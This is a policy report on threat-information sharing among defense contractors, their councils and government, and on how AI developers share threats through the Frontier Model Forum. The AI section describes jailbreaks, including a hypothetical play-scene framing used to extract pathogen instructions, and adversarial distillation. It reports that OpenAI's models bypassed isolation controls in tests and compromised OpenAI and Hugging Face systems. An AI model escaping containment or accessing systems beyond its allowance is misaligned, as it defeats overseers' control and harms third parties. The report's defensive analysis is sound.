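*Bridging the Trust Gap* (2023), a Columbia University report by the New York Cyber Task Force, argues that the government has usually dealt with companies as a purchaser, regulator or law enforcer, and that none of these roles suits day-to-day cooperation against attackers. The report is based on interviews with people in industry and government, but the task force's members came mostly from companies, law firms and universities, so it is a better guide to how industry sees the government than to how officials behave.

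DoD buys a defense contractor's products and also writes the security rules in its contracts, so the roles of customer and regulator overlap more than they do for most companies. A bank's regulators, for example, are not usually its biggest customers.

The Justice Department, rather than DoD, brings the fraud cases. But the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which is part of DoD, helped with a recent case against Honeywell Aerospace. DoD may also release a contractor's incident report for law enforcement purposes. A cautious lawyer would therefore assume that anything a contractor tells one part of DoD could reach the others.

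Companies may still be able to cooperate with an agency that has power over them. The task force pointed out that financial services is among the most heavily regulated sectors and also among the most engaged with federal partners. But banks depend less on government contracts than missile makers do, so their example is better evidence of how companies cooperate with a regulator than of how they cooperate with a government customer.

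### What a disclosure can cost

Losing a contract is the hardest of these harms to document, because an official who has lost confidence in a bidder's security may never say so. No published figures show how often a report to DoD leads to a lost contract.

Fraud cases are better documented. The False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law against dishonest contractors, lets the government recover money from companies that submit false claims for payment. Since 2022, the Justice Department has used it against contractors that charged the government while failing to meet their contracts' cybersecurity requirements.

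In November 2026 the related companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that the government alleged the companies knew between 2018 and 2024 that they weren't meeting security requirements. They had allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards, and had not written and updated the required security plans. Ingersoll Rand, which bought ILC Dover in June 2024, told Starks that it had fixed the problems by that October and settled without admitting liability.

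The whistleblower was ILC's former director of cybersecurity, who will receive $2.35 million. The Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) reports that Honeywell agreed to pay $2,042,518 over security requirements on one of its networks, and that the whistleblower who filed the lawsuit, also a former employee, will receive $375,823. Each whistleblower's share is about 18% of the settlement.

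These cases confirm that weak security can be expensive, but they don't show that talking to DoD gets a company into trouble. The allegations concerned missing safeguards and paperwork, and the information came from people who had worked at the companies, so keeping officials out of ND-ISAC's meetings would not have protected either one.

The cases also suggest that admitting a compliance gap to peers is risky. The act lets private citizens bring a case and share the proceeds. If an analyst at a competitor heard that a company had no security plan, she could in principle become a whistleblower too, although she would need much better evidence than a remark in a working group. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce a non-disclosure agreement against someone who reported fraud. A careful company might therefore ask its peers how they write their security plans without mentioning that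 it doesn't have one.

An intrusion isn't fraud, but investigating one may reveal that the company lacked a security control it had promised to have. A company in that position has reason to worry about what it tells DoD, though its contract requires it to report serious incidents.

The last danger is that an agency may release the information under freedom of information law, and journalists, competitors or foreign governments could then use it. That law exempts some confidential business information, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) adds an exemption for threat information that companies share under its terms. While that act is in force, the risk of public release is probably the weakest reason to withhold a technical warning.

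### Officials in the room: the NSIE

The NSIE, the telecommunications exchange on which DSIE was modeled, is the best counterexample to the claim that companies need privacy from officials. In March 2001 its government side had 12 members, according to the National Communications System. They included the FBI, the Justice Department, the Secret Service, the CIA, the National Security Agency and DoD, all under the same kind of nondisclosure agreement as the companies.

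Companies still described break-ins at the NSIE's joint meetings, and the list of topics included information about security products and tools. This weakens the inference that ND-ISAC's members probably don't pass their opinions of vendors to the government, at least if the supposed reason is that companies are unwilling to share such opinions in front of officials.

The National Communications System recalled that in 1991 the government wanted to avoid risk whatever the cost. Through joint meetings in the NSIE and similar groups, officials came to understand that companies have to weigh the cost of a defense against the harm it prevents. A group without officials can't educate them in this way.

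But the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the General Services Administration at first declined to sign the nondisclosure agreement, so both missed the early meetings. The FCC signed later, and by 2001 the General Services Administration was reconsidering. The Department of Energy gained a place in 1997 but never signed the agreement or named a representative. The Justice Department joined the same year but took part only sporadically.

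The guide doesn't give the agencies' reasons. A regulator may hesitate to promise to keep quiet about something it might later have to act on, and a purchasing agency may not want information it can't use about a supplier. The early NSIE met without the companies' main federal regulator or a major government purchaser. Regulator and purchaser are two of the roles thought to make contractors cautious around DoD.

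The NSIE is therefore a limited counterexample. It shows that companies will discuss break-ins with investigators and intelligence officers who have promised confidentiality, but it shows less about how they behave in front of an agency that can fine them or cancel their main source of income. DoD belonged and was a customer, but the telephone companies had millions of others. The FCC's later membership is better evidence, because the guide reports no loss of trust after the FCC signed, though the guide is partly a self-assessment.

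More recent evidence also suggests that the terms matter more than whether officials are present. Visner (2026), who chairs the board of the space industry's ISAC, told a House subcommittee that his organization has agreements with several US agencies, although its members lead it and provide most of its money. At the same hearing, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that after the Department of Homeland Security suspended the legal arrangement protecting closed meetings between industry and government, leaders in several sectors canceled meetings and refused to share a cyber working group's findings. Montgomery was arguing for a replacement, so he had reason to stress the damage, but his account fits the NSIE's experience because the companies had been willing to talk to officials while they had legal protection.

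Contractors plausibly speak more freely among themselves than when DoD is present, especially about compliance, but nobody has published a comparison of what the same companies say in each setting.

### What CISA 2015 protects

Congress passed CISA 2015 to make companies less afraid to share threat information. The law is separate from the agency with the same initials. Senator Gary Peters has accused Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, of confusing the two.

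According to Cybersecurity Dive, the law protects companies from private lawsuits, antitrust liability, disclosure under public records laws, and regulatory enforcement. Some of these protections matter within a group such as ND-ISAC, while others matter mainly when information reaches an agency.

| Protection | Between companies | From a company to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Liability: blocks lawsuits over sharing that follows the act's rules | Applies | Applies |
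| Antitrust: lets competitors exchange threat information | Applies | Seldom an issue |
| Disclosure: exempts the information from federal and state public records laws | Matters only if the information later reaches an agency | Applies |
| Regulatory use: restricts enforcement based on the information | Matters only if the information later reaches a regulator | Applies |

When the engine manufacturer warns the radar manufacturer about a hostile server, it therefore relies on the liability and antitrust protections and on the act's explicit permission for companies to share threat information with each other. If the server turned out to belong to an innocent business, that business might sue over the lost traffic. The act would give the companies a defense if they had followed its rules, including the requirement to remove personal information.

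The protection covers informal contacts as well as formal reports. Representative Andrew Garbarino said at a 2025 hearing that it covered "numerous informal daily exchanges", according to The Record's *Lawmakers push for reauthorization of cyber information sharing bill as deadline looms*. Waiting for a lawyer's approval could make a warning useless, and witnesses said the act let security chiefs decide what to share instead.

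ND-ISAC's non-disclosure agreement is a contract, so it still binds members to confidentiality if the act expires. DSIE operated for about seven years before Congress passed the act, so contractors can share information without it, though they may need more legal advice.

The act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The definition of an indicator is fairly broad and can include a vulnerability or the harm that an incident caused. It is unlikely to include an analyst's low opinion of a vendor or the fact that a company never wrote a security plan, so the act gives the least protection to the information that contractors have most reason to keep from DoD. *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, an article from the law firm Wiley, criticizes the narrow scope and recommends wider protection from liability and antitrust claims.

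Sharing threat indicators doesn't release a contractor from its other obligations. If prosecutors learn from a former employee that a company ignored its security requirements, the company can't use its past sharing as a defense.

### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress passed the act with a ten-year term, which expired on September 30, 2025. Since then Congress has renewed it only for short periods, usually in government funding bills.

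| Period | Status of CISA 2015 |
|---|---|
| 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under the first extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force under the second extension |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under the third extension |

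Bureaucracy Times takes the dates of the law's two lapses from the CISA agency's guidance, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) gives a matching history. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the third extension came in a stopgap funding bill in September. Matishak (2026) writes in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the law has lapsed "a handful of times", but the other accounts support only two.

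On December 8, 2026, three days before the next expiry, the House introduced another stopgap bill that would fund the government through March 19 and extend the act again. Neither chamber had passed it when Matishak reported on it that day.

A longer renewal has support in both parties. In November 2026, 35 industry groups asked Congress to keep the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). The obstacle has been Paul, who wants any long renewal to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He is about to lose the committee chair because Democrats won the Senate. His expected successor, Maggie Hassan, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, so a long renewal may have better prospects in 2027.

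### What happened when the law lapsed

A lapse in the legal protections affects only new information. Sharing remains legal, and what companies shared earlier stays protected. In MeriTalk's *Shutdown leaves cyber info sharing in legal limbo experts warn*, a former senior official at the CISA agency explained that companies with a new incident would first have to discuss the risks of sharing with their lawyers, including public records requests and law enforcement involvement.

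A lapse also creates doubt about sharing within private groups. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025) says the first extension cleared up ambiguities about companies' participation in ISACs. In October 2025, a member of ND-ISAC might reasonably have asked whether it could still discuss an attack with a competitor as freely as it had in September. One of Peters's bills would have covered the first gap retroactively, but Congress hasn't passed it.

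The Congressional Research Service warned that if the act lapsed, companies might become less willing to share with the government and each other, and that some exchange of information between companies "may collapse" without the act's explicit permission. But Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported on the eve of the first lapse that the Department of Homeland Security planned to keep its automated sharing system running.

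The little evidence available suggests that the lapses had a small effect on sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share or expanding their efforts. ND-ISAC hasn't published figures for the lapses. Its members already had agreements, contacts and habits, so they were probably among the companies least likely to stop sharing.

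The uncertainty would affect a new group more, and one for AI developers would also face the problem that the act doesn't specifically address AI. Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the act's definitions cover much of what AI companies need to share. He would still like Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

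### The case against silence

If companies warn only each other, the government may not notice that many small incidents belong to one campaign. The Congressional Research Service says this problem led to CISA 2015, as officials didn't know the extent of the threats and lacked the information to reduce them. Voluntary sharing evidently didn't solve the problem, since Congress created a reporting requirement through CIRCIA seven years later.

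Suppose an attacker sends the same email to three ND-ISAC members and 20 small suppliers that all work on one missile. The three members block the email and warn other members. They don't have to report it to DoD, because it affected no covered defense information. DoD knows which suppliers work on the missile, but it doesn't know about the email. The suppliers don't belong to ND-ISAC, so they don't get the warning.

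If one of the members had told DCISE, the office could have warned the 1,300 or so companies in its program without naming the source. Officials could also have checked the attacker's server against classified intelligence, which ND-ISAC's members generally can't do. Most of the harm from not reporting falls on companies that had no say in the decision.

The most serious break-ins reach DoD anyway because of the reporting clause, as contractors could point out, but blocked attacks can be just as informative. A contractor that stopped an email like the one that exposed the PowerPoint flaw at Lockheed Martin in 2009 would probably have no duty to report it under the current clause.

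They could also reply that DoD needs the technical details and not the company's name. The technical details are enough to block a server, but DoD would have learned from the name which program the attacker was interested in. A company could name the program instead of itself, provided that enough companies work on it to hide the source.

A more common complaint is that the government gives too little back. *CISA 2015 Reauthorization* refers to an "absence of meaningful reciprocal sharing" by agencies and too much low-value information. At the 2025 hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell said companies in his district often told him that the only person cleared to receive a classified warning was their chief executive, who is "not the engineer." DCISE issues a thousand or so threat products a year, which is some evidence that DoD does better than other agencies, although the number doesn't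 show how useful the products are. Even if the complaint is fair, it explains why a company might not bother to report an attack but does less to justify leaving other suppliers without a warning.

The most serious reply is that officials would learn no more if they joined the conversation, because members would stop saying anything useful. That may well be true of compliance problems and half-finished theories about an attack. The argument is much less convincing for a confirmed malicious address, which a company can send to DCISE without inviting officials to a meeting. The engine manufacturer could post its full report for peers and send DoD the technical details on the same day. No public figures show how many ND-ISAC members do this.

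## How the group deals with government: the Sector Coordinating Council

ND-ISAC's members exchange warnings, but a separate body, the Defense Industrial Base Sector Coordinating Council (DIB SCC), speaks to the government on security policy. If the radar manufacturer's executives think a federal security rule is unworkable, they can raise the problem in the council, which meets with officials.

Those officials have a matching council. DoD leads it, and its members include the FBI, the National Security Council, and the departments of Energy, State and the Treasury.

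| | ND-ISAC | DIB SCC |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Exchanging threat information among members | Representing the industry to government on security policy |
| Funding | Members' dues | No dues; voluntary contributions for particular projects |
| Staff | Eight employees in 2024 | Supplied by ND-ISAC |
| Member list | Not public | Public |
| Role of ND-ISAC's executive director | Runs the organization, with no vote on its board | Vice chair for operations, with a vote on the executive committee |

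CISA's list of the industry council's members has nearly 160 entries, including ND-ISAC itself. The list is somewhat out of date, since it includes both RTX and United Technologies, which are now one company. Outsiders can't tell how many of these companies also belong to ND-ISAC, but the overlap is probably large because the council can automatically enroll any ND-ISAC member that agrees.

### The 2024 charter

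The council's members ratified its current charter in August 2024. To join, a company must be a DoD contractor, one of its important suppliers, or a company that does relevant research. It must also have a legal or business presence in the United States and must not be controlled by a "foreign power". The charter uses the definition of that term in US surveillance law, which mainly covers foreign governments and groups they direct, so a private foreign owner doesn't disqualify a company. CISA's membership list includes the US arms of Britain's BAE Systems, Sweden's Saab and Europe's Airbus.

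The DIB SCC charter excludes "Federally Registered Lobbyists, Consultants, representatives, attorneys or others who are not employees" of member companies or their trade associations. It is unclear whether this bars every registered lobbyist or only those from outside firms. Trade associations, such as the Aerospace Industries Association, can join under either reading.

The council is not allowed to charge dues. When its leaders approve a project that needs money, they can seek voluntary contributions or outside funding. ND-ISAC's executive director manages that money through ND-ISAC's budget. ND-ISAC also provides the council's staff and website, so ND-ISAC's dues-paying members appear to subsidize a council that other companies can join for free.

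The members elect a principal vice chair, who serves for three years, then becomes chair for three years and chair emeritus for up to three more. One election can keep the same person in the leadership for nine years. ND-ISAC's executive director serves as vice chair for operations without being elected, for as long as he or she runs ND-ISAC.

The director has considerable power. He or she handles the council's daily business, coordinates its communications with DoD and other agencies, and identifies which significant decisions need a vote by the executive committee. The director also has one of the committee's four votes.

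The council notifies a member that misses two meetings in a row and removes it after a third. Since the council has to meet only twice a year, a company could stay away for more than a year before losing its seat. The executive committee can also remove a member for misrepresenting its eligibility, breaking the ethics rules or acting against the council's purposes. The vice chair for operations proposes these removals, and the member can apply to return after a year.

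The council must notify participants of their duties under antitrust law and keep a record of their acknowledgments. Competitors can legitimately discuss what a new security rule would cost, but they could break the law by agreeing on how much of that cost to add to their prices. The council can use the acknowledgments as evidence that it warned participants, but the acknowledgments don't give anyone immunity.

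The ethics rules address another temptation. Members may not use their closed meetings with officials to pursue contracts or learn about DoD's purchasing plans.

### The legal cover for closed meetings

When the government asks a group of outsiders for collective advice, the Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires public notice, open meetings and balanced membership. Companies would be reluctant to describe weaknesses in a missile factory's network under those conditions.

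The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) solved this problem in 2006 by establishing the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a legal framework under which industry councils could meet with their government counterparts. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) exempted these meetings from the advisory committee act, under a power Congress gave the department in 2002. The meetings were normally closed to the public, but a federal official had to approve each one.

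A former CISA employee points out in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that meeting records could still be subject to freedom of information requests despite the exemption, contrary to what many people believed.

CIPAC's rules also help explain why the contractors have two organizations. Under the 2022 charter, an industry council advising the government couldn't require members to pay dues, and had to publish its charter and member list. ND-ISAC depends on dues and keeps its membership confidential, so it couldn't have served as the advisory council without changing both practices. But the charter allowed councils to form non-profit organizations for other work.

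### What happened to CIPAC

DHS abolished CIPAC in March 2025, citing President Trump's order to reduce the federal bureaucracy. Its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) also abolished the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board.

The councils had lost the legal basis for giving the government collective advice in private, though they could still meet by themselves and individual companies could still talk to officials. The oil and gas industry was one of those that responded by withholding information, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). It is unclear whether the defense council canceled any meetings. Its charter still names CIPAC as the source of its authority.

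Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, later told CyberScoop that the old framework had never focused explicitly on cybersecurity. That may be true of the original charter, but the 2022 version mentions cybersecurity repeatedly.

On July 1, 2026, DHS established a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Its initial term is two years, which DHS can renew. It keeps councils for individual sectors and adds regional councils and councils for industries that span several sectors.

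The new framework gives the government more control over who takes part. Under CIPAC, companies ran their own councils and chose their own members. FDD reports that the agency responsible for a sector can now recommend members, but CISA's director makes the final decision. For the defense industry, that agency is DoD, so it can recommend which of its suppliers should advise it. The defense council's automatic enrollment of ND-ISAC members may have to end, or at least become subject to CISA's approval.

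FDD thinks CISA could use these powers to bring the right companies together faster in an emergency. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, an article by a former CISA official, warns that more federal oversight could reduce the independence that helped make the councils useful for candid discussion.

Sources also disagree about legal protection. Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections, while FDD writes that it preserves CIPAC's legal protections. ANCHOR-CI does keep the exemption from the advisory committee act, which CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes from the DHS notice. But that exemption only lets a council meet in private and doesn't protect companies from lawsuits.

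CIPAC may have offered less protection than its participants remember. HIPAA Journal says the lost protection covered antitrust and regulatory exposure. But the defense council collected antitrust acknowledgments while operating under CIPAC, which it would have had little reason to do if CIPAC had removed the antitrust risk. Still, Errol Weiss of the health sector's ISAC told Smart Cities Dive that industry leaders had relied on CIPAC's legal protections to speak candidly, so they may say less now even if they were mistaken about the law.

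CISA was still setting up the new structure in September 2026, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). The July notice had left many details, such as ethics rules and meeting procedures, to later documents. The defense council may again have a legal basis for closed meetings, but it is unclear whether CISA has approved the council or its members.

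### The comments on NIST's security standard

In July 2023, ND-ISAC sent comments to NIST on a draft revision of SP 800-171, the standard for protecting sensitive unclassified information on contractors' systems. This is the best public example of the contractors' policy work, and it came from ND-ISAC rather than the council, so the two bodies divide their work less strictly than their descriptions suggest.

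ND-ISAC objected mainly to "organization-defined parameters", which are blanks in the standard for an agency to fill in. For example, the draft required systems to limit failed login attempts but left the number open. In comments that Shirley submitted, ND-ISAC explained that most contractors run company-wide systems that support many contracts and civilian work, so a number chosen for one contract could affect all the other work.

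Suppose the Navy wanted the engine manufacturer to lock an account after three failed login attempts and the Army wanted five. The company could satisfy both by choosing three, but then the Navy's rule would also govern the company's Army work and civilian business. Other blanks might be harder to reconcile. ND-ISAC also asked who would pay for such changes and whether a company's security certification would remain valid afterward. It warned that the blanks could drive suppliers away from DoD.

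Many commenters asked NIST to remove the blanks. Others asked for a recommended range of values that would suit most contracts, with exceptions for contracts that needed more security.

ND-ISAC asked for easier rules in some comments, but in others it raised concerns that requirements were too weak. In one, it questioned whether NIST meant to weaken a requirement by relying on users to lock their own devices. In another, the small business group objected to the words "as necessary" because any company could claim to comply. The group wanted the organization to set a definite frequency instead, which meant adding the kind of blank that ND-ISAC asked NIST to remove elsewhere. ND-ISAC made a single submission on behalf of about 140 companies, which evidently didn't have to agree on everything in it.

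Shirley wrote for ND-ISAC again in January 2024, this time on behalf of about 150 companies. ND-ISAC had softened its position and now proposed that NIST and industry develop a menu of values for the blanks that would cover most situations. It also asked NIST to delay the revision until it had been tested in exercises with experts from government and industry. NIST published the final version that May with the blanks still in it, so ND-ISAC didn't get the removal it had first wanted or much of a delay.

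### DoD's call to join

On May 7, 2024, DoD called on all contractors to join ND-ISAC and the council. It did so when announcing how it would carry out its part of a new White House memorandum on protecting critical infrastructure. ND-ISAC reported that DoD also thanked the two bodies as key partners.

DoD's call to join the council is better understood as general encouragement to take part, because DoD can't have expected every contractor to accept. The council needs half its members present for a vote, so if all of the about 80,000 contractors covered by the reporting clause joined, about 40,000 would have to attend.

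DoD still recommended ND-ISAC less than four months after the group asked NIST to delay its standard, so the criticism evidently hadn't ended DoD's support. But this is a fairly mild test of ND-ISAC's independence, because the letters were addressed to NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce, and didn't directly target DoD, even though DoD's contractors have to follow the standard.

DoD also has reason to value such criticism. If a rule would force contractors to rebuild their networks for each contract, DoD would probably rather find out before suppliers raise their prices or stop bidding. Members fund ND-ISAC, so DoD can't punish it for an unwelcome comment by cutting a grant.

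### One director, two roles

Sharing an executive with ND-ISAC is practical because the council can't charge dues and would struggle to hire its own. The director can also learn from ND-ISAC's members which rules cause trouble and raise the problem with officials. Shirley knew DoD from the inside because he had run its Cyber Crime Center.

The risk is that information shared for cyber defense could be used in policy arguments. If DoD proposed cutting the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 24, the council might want to show that investigations take longer than a day, and the best evidence could be in reports that companies had shared confidentially through ND-ISAC. The director could describe the cases without naming the companies, but the companies had shared them to help their peers stop attacks, not to influence policy. An official who knew which contractors had recently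 been attacked might also guess the sources.

Members might hesitate to tell ND-ISAC about an embarrassing failure if its director is about to meet their biggest customer. The council's charter requires members to respect the sensitivity of information and consider the harm a leak could cause, but it has no specific rule on what the director may pass between the two bodies. ND-ISAC's non-disclosure agreement may cover this. There is no public evidence that a director has misused members' information or that members have held back for this reason.

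ND-ISAC could reduce the risk by asking companies for permission before using their reports in policy work, even with the names removed. Giving the council a different vice chair would separate the roles more completely, but ND-ISAC has only eight employees and might have to hire someone for the job.

The legal separation between the council and ND-ISAC has been useful, even though they share a director. When DHS abolished CIPAC, the council lost its legal protection for advising the government in private, but ND-ISAC's members didn't need that protection to exchange warnings with each other. If one organization had done both jobs, its members might have been unsure whether they could continue either.

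ANCHOR-CI could complicate the arrangement because, according to HSToday, the councils need CISA's approval for their leaders as well as their members. ND-ISAC can still choose its own executive director, but if CISA rejected that person as the council's vice chair, the council would have to change its charter or operate outside the new framework.

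## What AI developers have built so far

Six large AI developers have agreed to tell each other about threats to their models. They do so through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit they fund. The US government has proposed an information sharing center for AI, the AI-ISAC, but there is no public sign that it has opened. In July 2026 the government announced Gold Eagle, a group that deals with software flaws found by AI systems. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a private standards body.

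| | FMF agreement | Gold Eagle | AI-ISAC | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In use since 2025 | In use since July 2026 | Proposed in July 2025; no known launch date | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Who runs it | A non-profit with a board from the member firms | The Treasury, with other agencies | The Department of Homeland Security would lead; industry's role is undecided | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
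| Who pays | The members | The government, from existing resources | Not public | Not public |
| Do officials take part? | Not in the sharing so far | Yes | Yes | The plan has no government oversight |
| Do recipients learn the source? | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the FMF's *Our mission*, members pay fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. The FMF is a 501(c)(6) business association, as DSIE was after it left its trade association. It also develops safety practices and supports research, but it doesn't lobby.

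The members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers risks unique to "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws in a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards) and poisoned training data | A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent |
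| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it | The internet address of a group trying to steal a model |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | An unreleased model carries out a cyberattack without human help |

Information about dangerous capabilities is probably the hardest of these to share, because a developer that tells its rivals what an unreleased model can do also reveals how far its research has advanced.

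The Frontier Model Forum has published some of its rules on how members may use the information they receive. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security, including threat detection, model testing and better safeguards.

Suppose one developer discovers that its chatbot will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen if the user presents the question as a scene in a play. The developer sends the prompts to the other five members. They are allowed to test the prompts on their own models and create similar examples to train those models to refuse, but not to use the prompts to convince a customer that the first developer's product is unsafe, because marketing is not on the list of permitted uses.

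The FMF mentions legal and technical protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and antitrust compliance, but its public descriptions don't cover how members label a report, which employees may read it, what happens if someone leaks it, or whether recipients learn who sent it. Withholding the sender's name might not achieve much in a group of six, because each recipient would have only five candidates, and a prompt written to fool one company's chatbot could reveal the source.

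### What members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers. It mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", requests that could have an honest or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how malware hides from antivirus software might come from a security analyst or a criminal. The FMF plans to share some of its tools privately because publishing them could help attackers.

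In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results "promising" and credited the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not give examples of the improvements or the number of reports. It is unclear whether all six members contribute. As with DSIE, the evidence that sharing helps comes from the organization itself.

The FMF also distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which it defines as formal notice to a government authority after an event that meets set criteria. It says near misses and early warnings usually belong in voluntary channels, and warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing group can trigger a duty to report. Contractors could make a similar argument for keeping some information from DoD. But the FMF's members would have to file many of the incident reports, so they have an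 interest in narrow reporting rules even if the argument is sound.

A serious incident can also affect companies outside the group. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), OpenAI said its models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The FMF agreement would presumably let OpenAI tell the other five members what it learned about the models' abilities. Hugging Face isn't a member, so it would need to hear from OpenAI some other way. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI shared anything about the incident through the FMF.

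### Developers outside the group

Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee on June 4 that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had six members, all of them party to the agreement. That is probably still true in December, because the FMF's *Publications*, which lists its papers and announcements through the summer of 2026, shows no new member since Amazon and Meta joined.

The FMF said in February that it would try sharing information with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this and hadn't named any outside participants. xAI, Nvidia, France's Mistral and the American startup Reflection are not members, and neither are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

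The 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires members to be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, to have a track record on safety and to be willing to contribute. A model counts as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A company a few months behind the leaders could therefore qualify. The public record doesn't show whether xAI or the others have applied.

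Their absence matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's. If Anthropic warns the FMF's members about a jailbreak, xAI won't necessarily hear of it.

### Sharing information about distillation

The best-known use of the FMF's channel concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher" model. The student can gain some of the teacher's abilities for much less than it would cost to develop them independently.

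Distillation is often legitimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* cites the example of a developer making a smaller, more efficient version of its own model. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation is a common way to create training data. The Forum is concerned about "adversarial" distillation, which Meserole described as industrial-scale distillation that violates the teacher model's terms of service.

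Meserole's main objection was about safety, because the student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and anyone can use the student for attacks if its developer releases it openly. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) adds the commercial objection that many leading Chinese models allegedly trained on Western rivals are cheaper or free. Information that helps stop a distiller may therefore protect both the public and the developers' profits.

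OpenAI and Microsoft accused DeepSeek of distillation shortly after it released its R1 model in January 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026. On April 6, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation.

It is unclear exactly what the companies agreed to, or whether Amazon, Meta and Microsoft take part. FDD wrote that the companies had "announced plans" to share information and publicly report Chinese efforts. But Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, described sharing that was already underway. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) credited Bloomberg. The companies may be relying on the 2025 agreement or on some addition to it.

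Distillation doesn't fit neatly into the 2025 agreement's categories. A campaign that uses stolen accounts looks like unauthorized access, which the agreement covers as a threat, but a distiller could also be a paying customer who asks a very large number of questions.

Sharing could help because a distiller can spread its questions across many accounts. Suppose a company opens 3,000 accounts with each of three developers, and each account asks 200 questions a day. No single account stands out, but together they collect 1.8 million answers a day. If one developer notices that its 3,000 accounts use the same odd wording and tells the other two, they can search for it.

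### Why antitrust law makes them cautious

The three developers compete for customers, so antitrust law limits what they can tell each other and what they can agree to do. The companies haven't published what they exchange about distillation. The table applies general antitrust principles to the hypothetical case above.

| What one developer might share | How it could help the others | Antitrust risk |
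|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses and repeated wording | They can search for the same campaign | Low |
| The customer behind the accounts | They can check whether they have the same customer | Higher, especially if the suspicion is wrong |
| What the accounts paid, including discounts | Very little | High, because rivals could use it to set prices |
| A proposal that all three refuse the customer | The distiller can't simply switch developers | High, because it could look like a boycott |

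In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that cooperating on cybersecurity was unlikely to violate it. According to FDD, their statement made an exception for information that could reveal important business details or affect prices. FDD thinks this exception has made AI companies cautious, since sharing large amounts of user data about suspected distillers could lead to prosecution.

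Companies have also lost some broader guidance. The Justice Department revoked its longstanding guidance on information sharing and collaboration between competitors around 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Return of the DOJ Antitrust Division’s Business Review Letters* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that on February 23, 2026, the department and the FTC opened a public inquiry into possible new guidance. The new guidance would build on the withdrawn guidelines from 2000, according to a comment from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University.

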